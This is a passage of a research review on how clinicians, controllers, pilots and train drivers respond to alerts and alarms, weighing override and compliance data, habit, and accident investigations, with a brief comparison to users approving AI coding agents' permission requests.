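Other researchers have had experts check whether physicians were right to override an alert, that is, to carry on with an order despite it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, mostly of alerts about prescriptions. Depending on the study, physicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, and experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

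The lowest of these figures may understate how well typical physicians did. It appears to come from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The study deliberately took 200 of the 300 from the physicians who overrode alerts most often.

Override rates alone are weak evidence of whether physicians made good decisions. The table uses figures from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients, as reported by Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

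| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Physicians overrode alerts about allergies and kidney function equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were justified and few of the kidney ones were. If physicians had judged each kind of alert by how often it was right, they should have followed far more of the kidney alerts. A general habit of clicking alerts away would explain why they didn't, but they overrode only 29 percent of the alerts about duplicate drugs, so they did not treat all alerts alike. They may also have disagreed with the guidelines that the reviewers applied to kidney function.

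Some of these systems ask physicians to give a reason for each override. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons were that the physician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers checked such reasons against guidelines and patients' records. But a physician can pick a standard reason from a list out of habit and it may still be true, so a true reason doesn't show that the physician considered the alert.

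A quick look at an alert may be worthwhile even if most overrides are justified. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Slight and colleagues that American physicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014. By that estimate, about 5.5 million of the dismissals were inappropriate and led to some 196,600 adverse drug events, or one for every 293 alerts dismissed. If physicians had prevented all these events by spending ten more seconds on each dismissed alert, they would have spent 49 minutes per event prevented. If they had prevented only one in ten, they would have spent about eight hours per event. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the events were, but the rational alternative to dismissing an unreliable alert may be to check it briefly rather than to obey it.

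### What physicians did after the first click

For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts appeared beside the order without interrupting the physician. The researchers chose them from the 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the sample was probably worse than average.

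Only 28 of the 382 alerts, or 7 percent, suited the patient's condition. Physicians overrode 93 percent of all the alerts, and the reviewers judged 92 percent of their responses appropriate. Because so few alerts were relevant, physicians could have achieved a similar rate by overriding nearly all of them without thought. The 28 relevant alerts are therefore a better test of whether physicians considered what they were shown, and they overrode 15 of them.

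In the department's log, physicians at first changed 182 of the orders after the alert and left 200 as they were. Each group contained 14 relevant alerts, so the first response had almost nothing to do with whether the alert was relevant. But Park and colleagues found that physicians often issued the same order again within 48 hours. Judging by their totals, this happened after at least 154 of the 168 irrelevant alerts that had first led to a change, but after only about one of the 14 relevant ones.

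Physicians may have withdrawn an order automatically, then looked at the patient and reinstated the order, or they may have withdrawn it to check. Either way, the final decision depended on more than the alert, and a researcher who counted only first responses would have missed this.

The numbers are small, however, and the reviewers could see what each physician had done, which may have influenced their view of the alert. The reviewers also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether responses were appropriate.

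A larger record suggests that physicians consider the patient to some extent. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department. Physicians overrode 57 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients, and the rate rose steadily to 69 percent for the least ill. Someone who dismissed every alert from habit would show no such difference. Physicians may have been more careful when a mistake could do more harm, as the expected-value rule requires. Alerts about very ill patients may also have been right more often, but the log did not record which alerts were right.

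Similar figures exist for AI coding agents, which write and run programs and ask the user's permission for certain actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but also that most requests are for safe, routine commands, and approving nearly all of those would be correct. An approval rate cannot show how many requests people read. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed, so they do not approve everything. Anthropic published the later figures when it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

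### Bedside alarms and machine-learning alerts

Researchers who record nurses' responses to alarms also have to decide what counts as a good response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes nurses in intensive care before and after they received a manual on alarms. The researchers called a response effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They called it ineffective if the nurse ignored the alarm, responded late, or silenced it without investigating.

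Effective responses rose from 39 to 47 percent after the nurses received the manual. To count as effective, a response had to include looking for a cause, which is closer to deliberation than a logged click is. But a nurse who silenced an alarm after seeing from across the room that a sensor had slipped would presumably count as ineffective. The figures also combine true and false alarms, so they don't measure how often nurses neglected a patient who needed help.

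Newer hospital alerts use machine learning to predict which patients are deteriorating. Many warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs antibiotics quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, which allow firmer conclusions about outcomes than a log does. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, an alert in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist together cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent.

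Staff therefore can't have ignored all of these alerts, but neither result shows how often they complied. In Thailand, most patients got antibiotics within an hour even without the alert, so staff who treated a patient promptly after an alert might have done so anyway. In the other trial, the pharmacist could have pressed for antibiotics even if the physician had dismissed the alert without reading it.

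Most research on these systems does not examine how the people who receive alerts respond to them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients. The others mainly tested how well the system predicted sepsis. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports on several Korean hospitals that introduced an alert for cardiac arrest. After the hospitals introduced the alert, staff moved patients with sepsis to stronger antibiotic treatment 2.6 hours sooner than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts.

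A hospital could use such a system to run the test for habit described earlier, by giving half its wards a stricter alert with a higher PPV and telling staff about the change.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Radar records, unlike most hospital logs, show afterwards whether an alert was true. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used them to look for a cry-wolf effect among American controllers, examining 495 alerts that warned of two aircraft coming too close. Overall, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports nearly the same figures from five control centres and appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

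Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. False alerts do not need an answer, so this pattern alone does not show a cry-wolf effect. Controllers who responded to every true alert and no others would leave 28 percent of alerts unanswered at the centre with the lowest share of false alerts and 58 percent at the centre with the highest. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded more slowly.

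In many cases, controllers had already told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so they often had little use for the alert. This may be why false alerts did them no harm. A cry-wolf effect is more likely among people who depend on an alarm to know that something is wrong, and the controllers' record is weak evidence about such people.

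The absence of an effect also does not show whether controllers weighed the odds or had simply learned to look at every alert. Between 42 and 72 percent of alerts were true, depending on the centre. A collision would be so much worse than a needless change of course that controllers who weighed the odds should respond even if far fewer than 42 percent were true. Either kind of controller should therefore have taken alerts equally seriously at all five centres. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a centre where almost all alerts were false.

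Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. The greater reliance makes sense because controllers were less able to find these conflicts themselves. The lower compliance is harder to justify because, under the two-detector model, people whose own evidence is poor should give an alert more weight. These controllers may have hesitated because they could not see why the alert had sounded.

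Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the rules that trigger these alerts. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had recommended changing both those rules and how controllers see the alerts. The two views are partly compatible, because a false alert can waste controllers' time without slowing their response to a true one.

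### Pilots under orders

Airline pilots work under the kind of order that Manzey and colleagues recommended for unreliable alarms. If two aircraft are on course to collide, a system called TCAS tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight crews and operators, international rules require pilots to obey unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, prevents it.

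Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of European radar data to find out whether pilots follow TCAS instructions. Both work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic in Europe. They examined 1,176 instructions that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the responses in two ways. One method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. The other allowed the pilot five seconds to react and the aircraft a normal amount of time to change speed. For the stricter method, the table uses the breakdown that Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, gave for the study's first edition.

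| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method with reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Counted as too weak | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The measured compliance rate depends heavily on the method. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and then pulls up at the standard rate will still be descending at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the alert. The strict method counts this as a failure, although the pilot met the standard. When reaction time was allowed for, 86 percent of pilots were at least moving the right way.

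Even so, many pilots did not fully obey. For instructions to climb or descend, the share of correct responses never exceeded 33 percent by either method. Pilots in level flight were the least likely to respond. By Michalski and Drozdowski's figures, 24 of 38 of these pilots made no clear response to an instruction to climb or descend, compared with 39 of 232 pilots who were already climbing or descending. Starting a manoeuvre may take more of a decision than changing one, though 38 pilots is a small sample.

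Pilots get these instructions too rarely in flight to have learned to ignore them through repetition. According to Drozdowski and Michalski, TCAS gave one instruction for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Any automatic response must come from simulator training. The low compliance is better explained by surprise, a reluctance to make sudden movements, or a decision that the instruction was unnecessary than by habit.

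There is some evidence that pilots deliberately disregard collision-avoidance instructions. In EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, pilots had not followed 15 percent of instructions. This is close to the 10 percent of radar cases in which pilots did not respond or did the opposite. When surveyed pilots did not follow an instruction, the main reason in 45 percent of cases was that they could see the other aircraft. These pilots were weighing the alert against their own evidence, which is deliberate but against the rules. It can also be a mistake, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height.

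Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots instructed by TCAS to level off often wait until they reach the altitude that air traffic control has given them. This delay, too, could be a reasoned choice. TCAS often gives the instruction because two aircraft are approaching their assigned altitudes quickly, although both are due to level off 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who knows this may conclude that the alarm is false. The pilot is usually right, but cannot be sure that the other aircraft will level off as planned.

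The radar data suggest that aircraft pass closer together vertically when pilots do not follow instructions. In close encounters, aircraft whose pilots followed an instruction to descend passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet when the pilots did not respond. For instructions to climb, the averages were 625 and 297 feet. These figures cover only seven encounters in which pilots obeyed and 26 in which they did not respond, and pilots may have ignored some instructions because they could see that the aircraft would miss each other. Flight recorders would show exactly when each pilot reacted, but airlines seldom share that data, and recorders do not show what the pilot could see through the window.

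## Observation, interviews and accident investigations

An observer in the cockpit could see where a pilot was looking during an alert and ask about it afterwards. Observers also see responses that computers don't record, such as a nurse's glance at a patient from across the room.

Interviews can reveal an operator's reasons, but they are weak evidence about habits. People pay little attention to habitual actions, so they may not remember them. When asked why they pressed a button, operators may give a sensible reason that they did not think of at the time. They may also be unwilling to admit carelessness, or admit it too readily if the interviewer seems to expect it.

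People's accounts are more useful when there are records to compare them with. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) describes a project that collected both for Lloyd's Register, which sets technical rules for ships. The project team questioned 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships about the alarms they dealt with every day and obtained more than 12 years of alarm logs. In the foreword, a Lloyd's Register executive blames part of the crews' difficulty on the many separate rules that each require an alarm, which nobody considers together until they all apply to one ship.

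### Doctors who don't read the alert

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that doctors with too many alerts probably neither read them nor decide against them. It proposes that overriding becomes a habit over time, set off by cues in the doctor's surroundings "with limited conscious intention". Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a sign that their alerts are irrelevant, but this assumes that doctors read the alerts and decide against them.

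The idea came partly from watching doctors at work. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (2020), Baysari, Zheng and colleagues describe shadowing teams as they prescribed drugs on ward rounds. About half of the orders set off at least one alert. The doctors overrode most of these alerts and rarely read them.

That is better evidence of inattention than a short handling time in a log, because the observers were in the room. But they could not tell whether a doctor had recognised the alert and already knew what it said. Baysari and colleagues mention another field study, in which doctors overrode some alerts and then discussed the information with the patient. Those alerts had been useful, although a log would show only that they were dismissed.

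Baysari and colleagues tested how reading time changes with experience by having 127 students enter 60 prescriptions in a system that was new to them. Alerts appeared for 10, 50 or 80 percent of the prescriptions. The students had to cancel a prescription if the alert was for a real error and override the alert otherwise. Everyone then entered 20 more prescriptions with the same ten alerts.

| Alerts in the first 60 orders | Median time on each later alert | Correct responses to later alerts |
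|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 s | 87% |
| 30 | 10.8 s | 91% |
| 48 | 10.2 s | 86% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on them but were no less accurate. They may just have become quicker at using an unfamiliar screen. The evidence of a bias towards overriding was clearer. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times as high when the student should override as when the student should cancel. Given an overall accuracy of 88 percent, students must have been right about 95 percent of the time when they should override and 81 percent when they should cancel.

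Baysari and colleagues suggest that students learned they didn't need to read the alerts, because overriding them let the students continue and nobody told them when they were wrong. This explanation is closer to deliberate choice than to habit, because it implies the students decided that reading wasn't worth the time, even if they had too little information to decide well. They had also been told to work as quickly as possible.

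Observers at an English hospital found that doctors' responses depended on what they could do about an alert at that moment. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, prescribers overrode 69 percent of alerts. They were less likely to act on a reminder to assess the risk of blood clots during a ward round than at other times, but reminders to review antibiotics showed no such difference. According to interviews, this was because doctors reviewed drugs on the round but generally did the clot assessments in the afternoon.

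The doctors seem to have put off only the task they could not do there and then. A general habit of clicking alerts away on ward rounds should have affected their responses to both reminders. Without the interviews, the researchers might have attributed the ignored reminders to carelessness.

### What junior doctors say about their own clicking

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for about half an hour each. Several described responding to alerts in a way much like a habit. One compared dealing with alerts to "whack-a-mole" and took in only the type of alert before cancelling it.

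Another doctor had read an alert the first time it appeared, but by the next day would have forgotten which drugs it named and would remember only that it was irrelevant. This matches Miller and colleagues' model of habit, in which a considered choice becomes routine. The danger is that a doctor who no longer remembers the reason for ignoring an alert is unlikely to notice when that reason stops applying.

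Some doctors had broken the pattern after changing roles or making a mistake, but said it was likely to return. One said that after a long time without another mistake, the brain becomes complacent again. This could be a habit resuming once the doctor stops making an effort, or the doctor could be overestimating the risk just after a mistake and gradually lowering the estimate.

Other accounts involved reasoning. One doctor argued that a really important alert would not have a button for closing it. Some paid more attention to alerts when a patient was unstable, but others found that such patients triggered so many alerts that they grew more tired of them. Doctors also clicked through alerts when a senior colleague had told them to prescribe the drug, presumably because the decision was not theirs.

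New doctors also learned from watching colleagues skip alerts and complain about the inconvenience. The habit and expected-value accounts both focus on what operators learn from their own responses, but these doctors could adopt their colleagues' practice before they had dismissed many alerts themselves. Copying experienced colleagues is a reasonable way to start if those colleagues once had good reasons for what they do.

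Newton and colleagues found that doctors often did not find it tiring to dismiss alerts quickly. The alerts they consistently described as tiring were ambiguous or hard to understand, and some doctors eventually began dismissing these quickly to save effort. "Alert fatigue" is therefore a poor name for automatic responding, because doctors may be worn out by the alerts they read carefully rather than the ones they no longer read.

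These accounts are limited because the doctors had volunteered for a study of alert fatigue and the researchers did not compare what they said with logs or observations. Many participants believed that senior clinicians suffered more from alert fatigue, but the more senior participants said they suffered less than they had as juniors. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* rests on similar evidence, and *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* used logs because support for the idea of habitual override had been mainly observational.

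### Operators who use context

In *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (2016), Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues studied a control room that supplies electricity to railway lines in London. Six operators, half of the room's staff, took part. During 18 hours of observation there were only 22 alarms. The operators expected half of them, because maintenance work on the line was bound to set them off.

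The researchers filmed each response and noted every 15 seconds what the operator was using. Operators were on the telephone in 59 percent of these intervals during expected alarms, probably to confirm details with the maintenance crew, but in only 13 percent during unexpected ones. During unexpected alarms, they mostly studied the display, using it in 52 percent of intervals, compared with 22 percent during expected alarms. The statistical test treated all 88 intervals as independent although they came from 22 alarms, so the differences are less certain than they appear.

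When an alarm came in, operators considered earlier faults at the same place, recent engineering work, how busy the trains were and whether anyone was near enough to investigate. They compared the alarm with similar ones they remembered. If none matched exactly, they stretched the evidence to fit a known case, which Dadashi and colleagues call extrapolation. The operators were thinking about the alarm's cause, though this method could lead them to the wrong one.

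The researchers showed operators a list of strategies and asked them to choose the ones they had used, which probably made the responses sound more strategic than they were. However, the operators answered straight after each alarm, and the video confirms that they consulted different sources for different alarms.

Operators worried about mistaking a real fault for an effect of maintenance, and described cases in which this mistake was made at first. Maintenance is a reasonable first assumption. If it causes 49 alarms in an area for every alarm from a real fault, an operator who always blames it is right 98 percent of the time. It is still best to call, because a telephone call takes little time and a real fault could endanger people on the track. The operators' use of the telephone suggests that they often called.

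The nurses observed in *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* (Bitan, Meyer and colleagues, 2004) could not have given each alarm this much attention. Each nurse looked after up to three babies, and each baby's monitor sounded about 17 times an hour. For a nurse with three babies, responding to all of the roughly 50 alarms with a treatment of average length (32 seconds) would have taken about 27 minutes of every hour.

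The researchers recorded the monitors' output for nearly 31 hours while an observer pressed a button whenever a nurse treated the baby. They then compared how often treatment followed an alarm with how often it occurred in any period of the same length.

| Starting point | Treatment within 15 s | Within 30 s | Within 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any moment | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Any alarm | 5% | 7% | 10% |
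| Oxygen alarm longer than 5 s | 9% | 11% | 20% |
| Heart-rate alarm longer than 5 s | 8% | 18% | 19% |

In the minute after an alarm, nurses were no more likely to treat a baby than at any other time. But after an alarm of more than five seconds, they were about twice as likely as usual to treat the baby. The first result alone therefore does not show that they had stopped listening to alarms. Nurses also responded more often to long breathing alarms, which were rare, but this finding is based on only eight alarms.

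Waiting a few seconds to check an alarm takes little effort. About half of the alarms stopped within five seconds, so nurses who waited that long could ignore those without looking up. Bitan and colleagues conclude that nurses used alarms as one source of information among several and fitted their responses into work they were already doing. For example, a baby can set off the oxygen alarm by moving an arm, which is a healthy sign, and a nurse who knows this might worry more if the alarms stopped.

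However, the contrast between long and short alarms may be exaggerated. According to the published figures, treatment followed about 41 of the 398 oxygen alarms within a minute, nearly all of them long. By chance alone, about 20 treatments should have followed the 190 short alarms. The way the researchers matched treatments to alarms may have attributed these treatments to long alarms instead.

Sicker babies have more alarms and need more treatment, so alarms and treatment could be linked even if nurses ignored every alarm. The researchers therefore looked at each baby separately. Babies who needed frequent treatment were still more likely to receive it after a long alarm, while treatment of the other babies was unrelated to alarms. Nurses apparently paid more attention to alarms from babies who were more likely to be in trouble, as they should under the expected-value rule.

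None of this shows that the nurses were deliberating. They could have learned through repetition to react to a sound only after several seconds. Bitan and colleagues spoke little with the nurses to avoid disturbing their work, and acknowledge that they cannot say what caused any particular response.

### Train drivers and the cancel button

A habit of complying can also be dangerous. British trains have had the Automatic Warning System (AWS) in its present form since the 1950s. As a train approaches a signal, it passes over a magnet on the track. A bell sounds in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it is yellow, double yellow or red. When the horn sounds, the driver must press a button within two or three seconds, or the emergency brakes stop the train. A yellow-and-black disc, the "sunflower", then reminds the driver of the warning.

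When the horn sounds, the driver must press the button at once and then slow down if necessary. Pressing the button without thinking is harmless in itself, but it also cancels the automatic braking, so the danger is that the driver then does nothing else.

McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board. 56 percent of them said they had "automatically" cancelled a warning at least once. Most of those drivers had noticed it between one and six times, and about 2 percent said it happened every day. The true figures could be much higher, since drivers can report only the occasions they noticed. But some drivers may have counted quick responses to warnings they had understood.

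The researchers also examined a sample of 11 horns from a train's data recorder. In seven cases, the driver began pressing the button before the horn sounded, apparently after seeing the magnet ahead. In the other four, the driver responded in 0.6 seconds on average. The driver also pressed the button once after a bell, which needs no response. This looks like a slip of habit, although a single press is weak evidence.

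The driver accelerated after five of the 11 horns. McLeod and colleagues consider this mostly appropriate, because the horn has many meanings. It also sounds for speed restrictions and some level crossings, and the driver has to know from experience which one it refers to. A driver can therefore press quickly and still drive carefully, provided they have worked out what the horn means. The speed of the braking decision would be better evidence than the speed of the press.

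McLeod and colleagues attribute many errors to this ambiguity. In one of their scenarios, the speed limit drops from 90 miles per hour on a stretch where trains never reach that speed. The horn sounds for the lower limit every time, and the driver rightly does nothing. One day, a signal just before the speed limit change is unexpectedly yellow and also sets off a horn. The sunflower looks the same as always, so the driver may think the horn is for the speed limit and fail to brake for the red signal ahead.

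A train driver may think about a warning and still misunderstand it. Industry records from 1996 to 2002 list failure to respond to a caution signal as the most common cause of passing a red signal. McLeod and colleagues think the drivers in these cases cancelled the warning correctly but misread the situation. The records cannot rule out that some drivers never considered the situation.

### Two red signals

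On 22 August 2007, an express from London passed a red signal near Didcot and stopped across a junction that another passenger train had only just cleared. Nobody was hurt. *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss at Didcot North junction* (2008), the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes what happened in the cab.

The signal before the red one was yellow. Two magnets on the approach to it, 180 metres apart, each triggered a warning. One warning was for a temporary speed restriction that did not apply to this train, and the other was for the yellow signal. The driver cancelled the warnings six seconds apart, taking less than a second to cancel the later one, and passed the yellow signal at 68 miles per hour without braking.

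RAIB's "most likely explanation" is that the driver expected the yellow signal to clear, had formed a wrong picture of the situation, had lost focus and so did not register the signal on the approach, and cancelled both warnings without checking the signal. The train company had cautioned in its driving policy that repeatedly cancelling warnings could lead to "semi-automated responses".

But there is evidence that the driver had already seen the yellow signal and had applied power to keep up speed, expecting the signal to clear. If so, the horn gave the driver no new information. The mistake began with that prediction, which is closer to a poor deliberate decision than to a habit, and automatically cancelling the horn then removed a chance to correct it. The driver had used this line only five times in the previous two years, so the prediction can hardly have come from constant repetition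 there.

Australian investigators put more emphasis on habit. After a train in Queensland passed a red signal in January 2018, the operator's internal investigation concluded that the driver had probably "unconsciously acknowledged" the warning, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) in *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*. Queensland's system, like Britain's, gave the same alarm for every restrictive signal, red or not. The ATSB found in *Automatic warning system alert limitations* that this and the "potential for habituation" made the system less effective at keeping trains from passing red signals.

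These findings differ in strength. The alarm's uniformity is a fact about the equipment. Investigators inferred from it that habituation was a potential problem, and the operator merely thought it likely that the driver lacked awareness.

An alarm can also be accurate but uninformative. CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for transport staff, describes a fault that made the horn sound at one British signal even when the signal was green. The railway temporarily kept the signal at yellow to match the horn, and set the next signal to turn green as each train approached. The horn was then always correct, but drivers who passed regularly would learn to expect a green signal next. The report to CIRAS raised the concern that they could become complacent. The railway has since repaired the fault.

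### What an investigation can establish

Investigators study cases in which something went wrong, and this selection is especially misleading with the Automatic Warning System (AWS), because the train stops if the driver does not cancel a warning. Almost every driver who runs past a red signal at speed with a working AWS must therefore have cancelled the warning, whether or not cancelling was a habit. A cancelled warning is thus hardly evidence of why an incident happened.

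Accident investigations lack a comparison with ordinary journeys. According to figures in RAIB's Didcot report, British trains passed a signal at danger about 0.9 times per million miles in 2007. If drivers heard a horn only once every ten miles, they cancelled more than 100,000 horns for each red signal they passed. The Didcot driver's quick response was not unusual either, since all four drivers' responses that McLeod and colleagues timed after a horn also took less than a second.

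Hindsight also affects how investigators judge a decision. RAIB's investigators knew that the yellow signal had not cleared. If it had, the driver would have saved a little time by keeping up speed, and nobody would have examined the recorder. The choice would have been just as risky, because the driver would have had the same information when making it. To judge the choice by the expected-value rule, investigators would need to know how often that signal cleared in time and how bad a collision could have been.

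Good investigators indicate how sure they are of their findings. RAIB's *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023) uses "probable" for factors that are highly likely and "possible" for those with some evidence but more doubt. The driver passed a red signal at 48 miles per hour and hit a stationary train. RAIB found that he had lost awareness of the driving task, probably because of fatigue. It considered it possible that a low workload and an expectation about the signal, based on earlier journeys, had also contributed.

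Fatigue and habit are different explanations, although a tired driver may fall back on habit more readily. The driver at Loversall Carr had an undiagnosed sleep condition and had been on duty since the previous evening. Investigators could establish both facts from medical evidence and work records, but they had no comparable record of what the driver was thinking as the signal came into view.
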